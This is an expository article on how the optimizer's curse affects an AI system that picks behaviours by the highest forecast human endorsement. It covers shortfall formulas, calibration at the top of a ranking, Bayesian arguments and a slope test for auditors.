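# The optimizer's curse when an AI's behavior is chosen by highest forecast endorsement

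## Choosing an AI's behavior by forecast endorsement

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect in which the option with the highest estimated value, when chosen for that reason, turns out worse on average than its estimate. This happens because options often rank first partly because their value was overestimated. It occurs even when the estimates are unbiased overall.

The optimizer's curse applies to one proposal for deciding how an AI system should behave. For each possible behavior, the system forecasts how many people would approve of it after thinking it over, then chooses the behavior with the highest forecast. Builders and auditors of such a system can expect the chosen behavior to win less approval than forecast.

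### The procedure

The system chooses from a list of candidate behaviors, called *options*. For example, a user might ask an assistant with access to their bank account to deal with an overdue bill. The assistant's options could include paying at once, paying and sending a notice, showing the payment and waiting for approval, and asking whether the user disputes the bill.

1. The system writes out its options.
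2. A *predictor*, here a language model, forecasts the *endorsement* of each option: the share of a stated group of people who would approve of it after a stated process of reflection.
3. The system carries out the *top-ranked option*, the one with the highest forecast, and logs the forecasts for all of them.
4. Weeks or months later, at *resolution*, the operator puts the behavior before the group, lets its members reflect in the stated way, and counts how many approve.
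5. The operator scores the predictor against that count and may add the case to its training data.

At resolution, the group judges only the behavior that the system chose. A panel could in principle judge every option on the list, but careful judgment takes a lot of time. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) describe a video lecture whose errors come to light only after five hours of fact-checking, which is too slow for collecting millions of judgments. They tried using quick guesses, which are easier to collect, to help predict the slow judgments. On estimation puzzles, people answered after 15 seconds and could revise their answers for another four minutes. The slower answers were more accurate, but by less than the researchers had expected, and they concluded that their dataset was unlikely to make a good test bed.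 For some behaviors, people may also not know what they think until they have lived with the result.

Parts of the procedure already exist in working systems. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, describes a DeepMind system that writes statements on which people with different opinions might agree. The Decoder reported that the system drafts 16 candidates and puts forward the one with the highest predicted welfare, averaged over the people concerned. The choice rule is the same, but the system predicts which statements people will prefer, not what they would think after a stated period of deliberation.

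### Approval-directed agents

The rule comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who described it in 2014 as an *approval-directed agent*. The agent estimates the rating that a particular person would give each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the simplest version, a question-answering system estimates how the person would rate the action from 0 to 1 if they understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. In a follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano writes this quantity as V(a), the extent to which the operator would consider action *a* a good one upon reflection. He adds that a formal version of V needs definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection".

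Christiano wanted an alternative to giving an AI a goal. A designer who specifies a goal has to say which futures are good, and a person might have to become far wiser than anyone is now to judge a whole future well. To judge a single action, a person only needs to know what the system knows. Christiano's example is a choice between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The judge only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the system's evidence. The rule also handles some questions of control without special provisions. Suppose users tell a system to shut down, and the system calculates that it could serve them better by staying on. If those users would, on reflection, want it to obey, then shutting down has the highest forecast endorsement, so the system shuts down.

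The rule also has drawbacks. A plan whose merits people cannot see gets a low rating, however good it is. A wide search for highly rated actions may also turn up one whose description alone distorts the reader's judgment, and Christiano notes in *Abstract approval-direction* that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker. The optimizer's curse is a milder problem but harder to avoid, because ordinary noise in the forecasts is enough to cause it, even when no option is manipulative.

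In the slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans discussed Christiano's rule, gave five days of thought as an example of the reflection, and pointed out that most of the verdicts would then be missing. Some developers now use endorsement on reflection as a standard without forecasting it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, counts a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection.

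### What a forecast must specify

Nobody can check a forecast like "Seventy percent of people would endorse this on reflection" unless the operator specifies in advance whose endorsement counts, after what reflection, and by when.

Forecast endorsement can vary a good deal with the choice of group. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported on a public forum about AI chatbots in which non-users were much less supportive than users of letting chatbots be offensive. The gaps generally narrowed after deliberation, as both groups moved toward each other. A forecast for users may therefore be badly wrong for the general public, and the size of the error depends on whether the operator asks before or after deliberation.

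The reflection could follow the procedure of a deliberative poll, which James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the steps. Organizers poll a random, representative sample, hand out balanced briefing materials, arrange small-group discussions and questions to competing experts, and then poll the same people again. Average opinion quite often changes substantially between the two polls. Longer or deeper reflection is hard to use. Christiano distinguishes hypothetical reflection, which can run as long as one likes, from reflection that people carry out, perhaps a week of work with AI assistance. Only reflection that people carry out produces an outcome to compare with the forecast.

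A forecast of endorsement has to specify a date because opinions change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls reflective endorsement "horizon-relative", meaning that people judge a course of events by the preferences they hold at the time. South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors is a small example. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's support for resuming construction was 57.0 percent at the start, 59.3 percent after the study materials and 59.2 percent after a three-day session. A forecast of 57 percent would have been right for the first date and about two points too low for the other two. These percentages exclude people who chose neither side, so a forecast also has to state whether it counts them.

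In the same study, Jang and colleagues used six language models to play 498 of the poll's real respondents, giving each simulated citizen a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Before any discussion, support for resuming construction ranged from 29 to 89 percent, depending on the model. After simulated debates, all six models had a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favored resuming it. Yet all six named the real result correctly when the researchers asked for it directly. Simulating a public and forecasting its verdict are therefore different tasks. A fair test of forecasting needs a poll that hasn't happened yet, because the result of a past poll may be in the training data.

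Real forums can meet all three requirements. In November 2025, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India read vetted briefings on AI agents, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They were wary of agents in medical and financial matters, but more open to them with safeguards, such as the agent requesting approval before it finalizes an action. The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were broad, about how people should use agents and where they see most value. A forecast needs a narrower question. For the overdue bill, forecasters might be asked, "Of 500 randomly drawn American adults who take part in a deliberative poll next June, what share of those who answer will approve of an assistant that shows the payment and waits?"

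### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

If 320 of 500 respondents approve, endorsement is 64 percent. If the forecast made in March was 70 percent, its error of 6 points is unknown until the June poll. The poll result is also uncertain, because another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. When endorsement is near 60 percent, the standard error is about 2 points for a sample of 500 and about 7 points for a sample of 50, so a small panel can make a good forecast look bad.

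A predictor is *calibrated* if, among cases with the same forecast, average endorsement equals that forecast. Ought, a research organization that collected such judgments, described calibration in terms of probabilities, with things judged 90 percent likely happening roughly 90 percent of the time. Suppose a predictor forecasts 70 percent endorsement for each of five options, and their measured endorsement is 62, 75, 68, 77 and 68 percent. The average is 70 percent, so the predictor is calibrated on these five, although none of its forecasts was exactly right. Calibration is not enough for choosing well. If average endorsement is 60 percent, a predictor that forecasts 60 percent for every option is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish good options from bad ones.

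The *Brier score* measures the error of probability forecasts. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. Evans and colleagues gave their participants the same target, mean squared error. An example in Evans's slides shows a person rating a claim by the politician Mitt Romney as 50 percent likely to be true after 20 seconds and 25 percent likely after 540 seconds. After long research, the claim is judged false, so the squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 between the two ratings.

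With endorsement there are many yes-or-no outcomes at once, one for each member of the group. Let *f* be the forecast, *e* the actual endorsement, and *y* a member's verdict, 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. Then

average of (*f* − *y*)² = (*f* − *e*)² + *e*(1 − *e*).

If the forecast is 70 percent and 60 of 100 people approve, each of the 60 contributes 0.3² = 0.09 and each of the other 40 contributes 0.7² = 0.49, so the average is 0.25. The formula splits this into 0.01 for the forecast's error and 0.24 for disagreement within the group. Even a perfect forecast of 60 percent would score 0.24, because no forecast can remove the disagreement. When the operator knows the share who approve, it is simpler to drop the disagreement term and use (*f* − *e*)² alone.

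### Ten ways to handle one request

This example uses invented figures to illustrate the sizes involved. The assistant has ten ways of handling the overdue bill. True endorsement across options of this sort is normally distributed with a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 8 points, so about two-thirds of options lie between 52 and 68 percent. The predictor's raw forecast for each option equals the true endorsement plus a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6 points. The errors are independent of the true endorsement and of one another. The panel is large enough to measure endorsement exactly. Averages are taken over many kinds of request, each with ten new options drawn in the same way.

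Independent variances add, so the raw forecasts have a variance of 8² + 6² = 100 and a standard deviation of 10 points, which makes them more spread out than the true approval rates. A typical set of ten forecasts would be 75, 70, 67, 64, 61, 59, 56, 53, 50 and 45 percent. The assistant carries out the option with the 75 percent forecast. When the panel meets some months later, perhaps 70 percent of its members approve.

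The log now holds ten forecasts and one outcome. A log like this, with forecasts for every option but an outcome only for the chosen one, is a *chosen-only record*. After 200 rounds it contains 2,000 forecasts and 200 outcomes, and each outcome is for the option that ranked first in its round.

Before the assistant acts, the operator must decide how far to believe the 75 percent forecast, given that the assistant picked that option because its forecast was high. Once the record has grown, the operator must also ask what anyone can learn from it about the predictor when nine in ten outcomes are never observed. For example, 76 percent of the panel might have approved of the option forecast at 70 percent, and the log would look the same.

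## Estimating how far the top forecast overstates endorsement

Suppose two options would each win exactly 60 percent endorsement, and the predictor forecasts either 54 or 66 percent for each, with equal chance. Each forecast is right on average. Three of the four equally likely pairs of forecasts contain at least one 66, so the higher forecast is 66 percent three times in four and 54 percent the rest of the time, which averages 63 percent. A system that picks the option with the higher forecast always gets 60 percent, so the top forecast overstates endorsement by 3 points on average.

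This example adapts one by James Smith and Robert Winkler, the decision analysts who named the optimizer's curse. Their 2006 paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*, attributes the disappointment to selecting the highest estimate. J. Richard Harrison and James March, who studied decision making in organizations, had described the effect in 1984 in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*. Their "postdecision surprise" is the outcome minus the estimate, so a shortfall is a negative surprise. They argued that even people who choose carefully among uncertain estimates should expect to be disappointed on average.

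### Proof that the average shortfall is never negative

Write *e*ᵢ for the actual endorsement of option *i* and *f*ᵢ for its forecast. The proof needs one assumption, which is that each raw forecast is right on average given the truth:

average of *f*ᵢ, given all the true endorsements = *e*ᵢ.

If the predictor could forecast the same ten options many times, with a fresh error each time, the average forecast for each option would match that option's actual endorsement.

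Let *t* be the top-ranked option and *b* the option with the highest actual endorsement. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof based on this chain:

*f*ₜ − *e*ₜ ≥ *f*ₜ − *e*_b ≥ *f*_b − *e*_b.

1. The first inequality holds because *b* is the best option, so *e*_b is at least as large as *e*ₜ.
2. The second holds because *t* has the highest forecast, so *f*ₜ is at least as large as *f*_b.
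3. The last term is the forecast error for option *b*. Which option is *b* depends only on the true endorsements, so this error averages zero.
4. The first term is the shortfall. It is never smaller than something that averages zero, so its own average is zero or more.

Step 3 would not work for the top-ranked option, because the forecast errors help determine which option ranks first. An option is more likely to become *t* if its forecast is too high. The average shortfall is zero only if the best option always has the highest forecast or ties for it. Otherwise it is positive.

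The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed, independent, or equally large. It gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Sampling error in the panel doesn't change the average, since a random sample is as likely to come out slightly high as slightly low.

### Options that are close together and options that are far apart

The size of the overstatement depends partly on how much the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler's basic case has three options of equal true value, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. If three endorsement forecasts fit this case and their errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, the top forecast is 5.1 points too high on average. Smith and Winkler regard equal options as in a sense the worst case, because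 even perfect estimates could not distinguish between them.

They then moved the three true values apart in equal steps. The 2006 article understates the shortfall in this case because of a simulation error, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes. For options one standard deviation apart, for example, the article gives an expected disappointment of 0.22, and the corrected figure is 0.54. The table uses the corrected figures and converts them to points for errors with a standard deviation of 6.

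| Step between options, in standard deviations of the error | Step in points | Expected shortfall, in standard deviations | Expected shortfall in points | Chance that the best option ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 5.1 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.78 | 4.7 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 6 | 0.54 | 3.2 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 12 | 0.21 | 1.3 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 18 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 98% |

The shortfall shrinks slowly at first. With options at 54, 60 and 66 percent, the system picks the best one almost three times in four, but endorsement still falls about 3 points short of the forecast on average. Part of this shortfall comes from rounds in which a worse option wins. The rest comes from rounds in which the best option wins, because it is more likely to win when its forecast is too high.

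For the overdue bill, paying at once and waiting for approval may have very different levels of endorsement, but five versions of the notice sent with the payment probably have similar levels. A system that fills its list with small variations on one behavior is therefore closer to the top row of the table.

### A formula for the shortfall

An operator doesn't know how far apart the true endorsements are in a given round, but can describe how they usually vary. Suppose true endorsement is normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*, and the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The standard deviation of the forecasts is then *s* = √(*τ*² + *σ*²). In the example of the overdue bill, *μ* is 60 percent, *τ* is 8 points, *σ* is 6 points and *s* is 10 points.

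The first step is to find the average error behind a forecast of a given height. If a forecast is 10 points above the mean, some of those 10 points reflect a better option and some are luck. In the normal model they divide in proportion to the variances. Error accounts for 36 of the 100 units of forecast variance, so on average 3.6 of the 10 points are error. In general,

average of (*f* − *e*), given *f* = (*σ*²/*s*²) × (*f* − *μ*).

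An option with a forecast of 70 percent therefore has a true endorsement of 66.4 percent on average, so the raw forecasts are not calibrated. This is consistent with the assumption that forecasts are right on average, which means, for example, that forecasts average 70 percent across options whose true endorsement is 70 percent. Options whose forecast is 70 percent are a different set, and more of them have a true endorsement of 65 percent than of 75, because true endorsements near the mean of 60 are more common.

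The second step is to apply the formula to the top-ranked option. Once the operator knows an option's forecast, learning that it ranked first gives no further information about its error, because the rank otherwise depends only on the other forecasts, whose errors are independent of its own. The formula therefore holds for the top-ranked option as for any other, and the operator only has to work out how high the top forecast usually is.

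Let *M*ₙ be the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top forecast is then *μ* + *s* × *M*ₙ on average. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral that a computer can evaluate:

*M*ₙ = *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(*x*) d*x*.

Here φ(*x*) is the density of a single draw at *x*, and Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all the other draws are lower. The factor *n* appears because any of the draws could be the highest. The result is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten.

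Putting the two steps together gives

expected shortfall = (*σ*²/*s*²) × *s* × *M*ₙ,

or, in words, the error variance divided by the forecast variance, times the standard deviation of the forecasts, times the expected maximum of *n* standard normals. With ten ways to handle the bill, the shortfall is 0.36 × 10 × 1.54, or 5.5 points. The top forecast averages 75.4 percent and actual endorsement averages 69.8 percent. (These figures come from unrounded values, so some sums here are off by 0.1.)

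If all the options have the same true endorsement, *τ* is zero and the forecasts differ only because of error. The formula then reduces to *σ* × *M*ₙ, which is Smith and Winkler's result for equal options. Ten equal options with 6-point errors would have a shortfall of 9.2 points. The shortfall in the example is 5.5 points because part of the top-ranked option's lead is real.

An operator can get two of the formula's three inputs, the number of options and the standard deviation of the forecasts, from the log. The standard deviation should be calculated among options for the same request, because a request for which every option is popular doesn't affect which of them ranks first. The third input, the error variance, is harder to get because the operator needs outcomes to estimate it. For example, a forecast standard deviation of 10 points could come from true differences with a standard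 deviation of 8 and errors with a standard deviation of 6, or the reverse. The expected shortfall is 5.5 points in the first case and 9.8 in the second.

A more accurate predictor reduces the shortfall and helps the system pick good options more often. If the errors in the example had a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 6, the shortfall would drop from 5.5 points to 1.6, and actual endorsement would rise from 69.8 to 71.5 percent.

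These figures are averages, and single rounds vary a lot. In the ten-option example, the shortfall has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the chosen option does better than its forecast in roughly one round in seven. One such round doesn't show that the predictor is free of the curse.

### Longer lists of options

The shortfall grows with the number of options. For 100 options, Cook's post *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives an expected distance of 5.015 standard deviations between the highest and lowest draws. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the expected maximum is half that, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The table keeps the example's other assumptions.

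| Options | Expected maximum, *M*ₙ | Average top forecast | Average actual endorsement | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 65.6% | 63.6% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85.1% | 76.0% | 9.0 |

A longer list raises actual endorsement, but by less than it raises the top forecast. The growing shortfall is therefore a reason to discount the apparent benefit of considering more options, though not in itself a reason to consider fewer. Going from 10 options to 100 raises the top forecast by 9.7 points and actual endorsement by 6.2. An operator who used the forecasts alone to decide whether 90 more options were worth the effort of writing them would overestimate the gain by more than half.

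The disappointment also grows more slowly as options are added. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which the disappointment for 30 equal options is around two standard deviations of the error. Going from 3 options to 30 therefore adds more than a full standard deviation, while going from 30 to 100 adds about half of one.

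Two options per request are enough to bias an average over many requests. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests with two options each, and its operator reports the average of the 1,000 top forecasts as the approval that users can expect. The reported average will be about 2 points too high, and more requests won't help, because the top forecasts tend to be too high. The statistician Andrew Gelman studied a problem of this kind with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, in work published in 2007 and done independently of Smith and Winkler. They considered decision trees in which each of many branches ends in a choice between two options. Gelman (2026) explains in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, that picking the better-looking option in each branch and then averaging the estimates overstates the value of the whole tree.

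The normal model is only an approximation for endorsement, which cannot exceed 100 percent. It should work reasonably well for the figures in the table and less well when many options are close to unanimous approval. The formula applies to raw forecasts with independent errors. If the options share some errors, or the predictor has already moved its forecasts toward the average, the shortfall will usually be smaller.

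### Shortfall and regret

If an option is chosen on a forecast of 75 percent endorsement and receives 70, the shortfall of 5 points measures the error in that option's forecast. The system may still have chosen the best option. Regret measures how much better another choice would have been. It is the endorsement the best option would have received minus the endorsement the chosen option received.

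Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, show how the two are related. They study companies that test several treatments, such as versions of a web page, in a randomized experiment and then adopt the one with the best result. In the notation used above, their identity is

(*f*ₜ − *e*ₜ) = (*f*ₜ − *e*_b) + (*e*_b − *e*ₜ).

The left side is the shortfall. The right side consists of the amount by which the top forecast exceeds the best option's true endorsement, and the regret. Berman and colleagues call the shortfall the "selective" winner's curse and the excess over the best option's true endorsement the "global" one. Ben-Haim, however, uses "regret" to mean the shortfall.

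The identity holds in every round as well as on average. Suppose the assistant carries out the option with the 75 percent forecast, 70 percent of the panel approve, and 76 percent would have approved of the option that ranked second. Regret is then 6 points. The top forecast was 1 point below the best option's true endorsement, and −1 plus 6 gives the shortfall of 5. Suppose instead that no other option would have got more than 70 percent. Regret is then zero, and the top forecast was 5 points above the best option's true endorsement. The shortfall is again 5 points, and the log is the same in both cases.

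In the ten-option example, the best option has an average true endorsement of 60 + 8 × 1.54, or 72.3 percent. The top forecast averages 75.4 percent, which is 3.1 points higher. The chosen option's true endorsement averages 69.8 percent, so regret, its gap from the best option, is 2.5 points. Before rounding, the two gaps add up to the shortfall of 5.5 points. More than half of the shortfall would therefore remain even if the system always chose the best option.

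The shortfall can be large even when there is no regret. If ten options have the same true endorsement, the system cannot choose wrongly, but with 6-point forecast errors, the chosen option's true endorsement still falls an average of 9.2 points short of its forecast. Adding 20 points to every forecast would likewise raise the shortfall by 20 points without changing the ranking or the regret.

A predictor can also have no shortfall and still lead to poor choices. If it forecasts 60 percent for every option in the example, its shortfall is zero on average, but the system in effect picks at random. It averages 60 percent endorsement, when the best option would have got 72.3. The regret is 12.3 points, about five times as large as with the noisy predictor, yet an auditor who compared the two by shortfall alone would prefer the predictor that forecasts 60 percent for everything.

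### Why the top-ranked option is still the best bet

An operator who knows about the curse might distrust the top-ranked option and take the second instead. With equal, independent noise this would be a mistake. In the example, the expected endorsement of an option with forecast *f* is

*f* − 0.36 × (*f* − 60) = 60 + 0.64 × (*f* − 60).

Every extra point of forecast still adds 0.64 points of expected endorsement, so the option with the highest forecast also has the highest expected endorsement. In the typical list of ten forecasts that starts with 75 and 70 percent, the expected endorsements of those two options are 69.6 and 66.4 percent. The first forecast is probably more inflated than the second, by 5.4 points against 3.6, but this difference is too small to cancel its lead of 5 points. Switching to the second option would lower endorsement by 3.2 points on average. The second option would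 turn out better in about a third of such rounds, but the operator can't identify those rounds from the forecasts.

Gelman makes the same point about decision trees, where the choices may be sensible and the mistake is to believe the estimates behind them. Berman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated experiments with two treatments. When the treatments differed, they recommended picking the one with the higher uncorrected result to keep regret low. When the treatments were equal, the choice didn't matter. Unless the difference was large, they recommended cross-fitting to predict how well the chosen treatment would do. Cross-fitting uses one part of the data to choose and another to estimate. Regret depends only on which treatment is chosen, so it makes sense to use all the data for the choice.

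The argument relies on the forecasts being equally noisy. If the predictor knows much less about the top option than about the others, more of that option's lead is likely to be error. Shrinkage moves noisier forecasts further toward the average, so it can put a different option first.

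## Checking calibration at the top of the ranking

The raw forecasts in the overdue-bill example are not calibrated, but an operator can correct them by replacing each forecast *f* with the option's expected endorsement, 60 + 0.64 × (*f* − 60). Whether the correction also removes the shortfall depends on the kind of calibration it achieves.

- A predictor is calibrated *singly* if it is calibrated in the ordinary sense, among all options with the same forecast.
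- It is calibrated *jointly* if each option's average endorsement also equals its forecast among requests with the same full list of forecasts. For example, among requests with forecasts of 75, 70 and 67 percent, the options forecast at 70 percent average 70 percent endorsement.
- It is calibrated *at the top* if, among top-ranked options with the same forecast, average endorsement equals that forecast.

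If a predictor is calibrated on the behaviors it ranks highest, their actual endorsement does not fall short of the forecast on average. Joint calibration across all the candidate behaviors guarantees this, but calibration on each behavior separately does not.

### The Bayesian argument

In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* distribution describes what someone believes about a quantity before seeing the data, and a *posterior* distribution describes what they should believe afterwards. In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that choosing a quantity because of the data does not change its posterior. His reason, quoted in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008), is that posteriors are "already fully conditioned on the data". The same argument can be applied to endorsement.

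1. The predictor has some information about all the options for a request. Call it *K*.
2. The forecast for each option is its expected endorsement given *K*.
3. The system finds the top-ranked option from the forecasts alone, and the forecasts depend only on *K*. Anyone who knows *K* can therefore work out which option ranks first.
4. Learning that an option ranked first adds nothing to *K*, so its expected endorsement is still equal to its forecast.
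5. This is true for every possible *K*, so the average shortfall is zero.

The argument works for any number of options and any distribution of errors. It doesn't contradict the earlier proof of a shortfall because the two rely on different conditions, and only a perfect predictor satisfies both. The earlier proof assumed that forecasts average out to the true endorsement among options that share the same true endorsement. Step 2 makes true endorsement average out to the forecast among cases with the same information.

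Senn illustrated the argument with 1,000 simulated experiments, each with ten drugs whose true effects were drawn independently from a known distribution. In half of the experiments he picked a drug at random, and in the other half he picked the one with the highest measured effect. The top-ranked drugs were better on average, but the slope of true effect on measured effect was 0.20 for the top-ranked drugs and 0.19 for the random ones. The theoretical value was 0.2 for both. At any given measured effect, the expected true effect was the same whether or not the drug had ranked first.

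Everything depends on step 2. It requires the predictor to have a correct prior and to use its information about all the options together.

### When the prior is wrong

A posterior is calibrated by construction, but only for cases that follow the prior. Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, explain this with a thought experiment. Someone draws true values from the prior, generates data from each, and keeps the values whose data match what was actually observed. The values that remain follow the posterior exactly. Real requests may not follow the prior, so this result doesn't guarantee calibration for them.

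Suppose the predictor's prior gives true endorsement a standard deviation of 12 points across options, when the real value is 8. The predictor then shrinks its forecasts too little, multiplying each raw forecast's distance from 60 by 0.80 instead of 0.64. Its errors still cancel across all options because the prior has the right mean, but the top forecast is 2.5 points too high on average with ten options and 4.0 points too high with 100. Dawid warned of this in a comment on *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, a blog post by Senn (2013). He wrote that the answer can become far more sensitive to the prior when people choose what to estimate by looking for the best result.

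A prior that treats every level of endorsement as equally plausible produces no shrinkage, so the shortfall returns to the 5.5 points of the raw forecasts. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) shows that a Bayesian with such an uninformative prior does have to adjust for selection.

Specifying a correct prior also takes a lot of knowledge. In the blog post, Senn drew samples of true values from a normal distribution and compared their shape with the original curve. Samples of 10 and 100 matched it poorly, and a sample of 1,000 matched it only fairly well. An operator who states that endorsement is normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8 is claiming about as much knowledge as they would have if very large panels had judged thousands of options. A record of 200 rounds that covers only the chosen options provides much less information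 than that.

### Ten options with the same true endorsement

Even with a correct prior, the shortfall can remain if the predictor treats each option separately. Suppose the ten options for a request are ten wordings of one behavior, so they all have the same true endorsement. This level varies from request to request, with a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 8 points. As before, each raw forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the operator multiplies the forecast's distance from 60 by 0.64.

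The same correction still calibrates each forecast on its own, because an option's true endorsement and forecast error have the same distributions as in the original example. But if a request's shared level is 60 percent, typical raw forecasts would be 69, 66, 64, 62, 61, 59, 58, 56, 54 and 51 percent. All the differences between them are error, and the correction only lowers the highest to about 66. Over many requests, the top corrected forecast averages 65.9 percent, which is 5.9 points above the average actual endorsement of 60 percent.

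Forecasts can be calibrated across all options but miscalibrated for the top-ranked ones, because the two checks cover different sets of options. Many options with a corrected forecast of 66 percent come from requests with a high shared level, where a forecast can reach 66 percent without a favorable error. These balance the options from lower-level requests that reached 66 percent because of a favorable error. But the top-ranked set includes exactly one option from every request, whatever its shared level, and that option always has the most favorable error in its request.

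The Bayesian argument fails here at step 2. Each forecast is the expected endorsement given that option's own raw forecast, but the other nine raw forecasts are also evidence about the shared level. A predictor that used all ten would average them, shrink the average slightly, and give every option the same forecast. That forecast would average 60 percent, and there would be no shortfall.

If the ten options have independent true endorsements, the raw forecast for one option contains no information about the others. Correcting each forecast separately then gives the same result as correcting them jointly. The top corrected forecast and the actual endorsement of that option both average 69.8 percent.

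Most real lists probably lie between these extremes. Suppose that half the variance in true endorsement is shared by all the options for a request and half is specific to each option. If the top raw forecast is 75 percent, correcting it alone gives 69.6 percent. The joint correction also depends on the other forecasts:

- If the ten raw forecasts average 60 percent, the expected endorsement of the top option is 67.1 percent. The low average suggests that part of its lead is luck.
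- If they average 70 percent, its expected endorsement is 71.4 percent. The request seems to be one for which most options are popular.

Once the predictor has used the whole list in this way, it needs no further correction for having picked the highest. Senn makes the same point about drugs from one chemical class. The results for the other drugs affect the estimate for the best one, but once those results are included, the estimate doesn't need adjusting because the drug ranked first. Kristensen and Parner report that, according to Dawid, Senn and others, estimates appear immune to selection because the priors treat the quantities as independent. With such a prior, a statistician can ignore the rest of the list.

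### The slope test

An operator can test for this problem without knowing how much the options share. For each request, the operator subtracts the average forecast from every forecast and the average endorsement from every endorsement. The operator then fits a line that predicts the endorsement differences from the forecast differences. If the line's slope, *β*, is 0.7, an option forecast 10 points above another for the same request gets 7 points more endorsement on average.

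The test assumes that forecasts and endorsements are jointly normal and that the options are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the statistical model. Let *s*_w be the standard deviation of forecasts within a request and *M*ₙ the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws, as before.

1. The top forecast is on average *s*_w × *M*ₙ above the average forecast for its request.
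2. The top option's endorsement is on average *β* times that distance above the average endorsement for its request.
3. If the forecasts for all options taken together are right on average, the shortfall is the difference between these two distances:

expected shortfall = (1 − *β*) × *s*_w × *M*ₙ.

If *β* is below one, people endorse the top option less than forecast on average. If it is exactly one, the average shortfall is zero, and if it is above one, people endorse the option more than forecast. If forecasts across all options are too high on average, that average excess adds to the shortfall.

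The table applies the formula to four predictors with ten options per request, using the same standard deviations and correction as before. Each predictor is calibrated on options considered one at a time.

| What the options for one request share | Slope *β* | Average top forecast | Average actual endorsement | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 0 |
| Half the variance in true endorsement | 0.74 | 68.1% | 66.0% | 2.1 |
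| All of their true endorsement | 0 | 65.9% | 60.0% | 5.9 |
| All of their forecast error | 1.56 | 67.9% | 72.3% | −4.4 |

In the last case, the predictor makes the same error for every option, perhaps because it misjudges the public's general attitude to AI assistants. The error doesn't affect the ranking, so the system always picks the best option. The correction treats the error as if it differed between options, so it moves the forecasts too close together.

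The regression needs to predict endorsement from the raw forecast. In the original example with independent options, that slope is 0.64, which gives the shortfall of 5.5 points. Regressing the raw forecast on endorsement would miss the shortfall, because the errors average zero at any level of true endorsement and the slope is therefore 1. Sampling error in the panel makes the estimated slope of endorsement on raw forecast less precise but does not bias it.

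Pooling options from different requests can also hide the problem. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared a language model's scores with reference ratings for four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the scores and 81 percent in the ratings. The correlation between scores and ratings was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts.

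Landesberg reports a within-prompt slope of 0.18, but this is the slope of score on rating. The product of the two slopes is the squared correlation, so the slope of rating on score is about 0.40. The published figures imply that this slope is about 0.8 when all prompts are pooled. An auditor who looked only at pooled data would think score differences were about twice as informative as they are when choosing between responses to one prompt. The formula could give only a rough estimate of the shortfall here, because the model used about 20 distinct scores and often gave several responses the same one.

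The slope test needs outcomes for at least two options per request, which a chosen-only record does not contain.

### Decision calibration

Joint calibration would rule out an average shortfall, but checking it directly is impractical. Even with forecasts rounded to the nearest 10 points, ten options have about 26 billion possible lists of forecasts, and the check would need many outcomes for each list. *Decision calibration* is a weaker condition that requires forecasts to be right on average among the cases in which they lead to the same decision.

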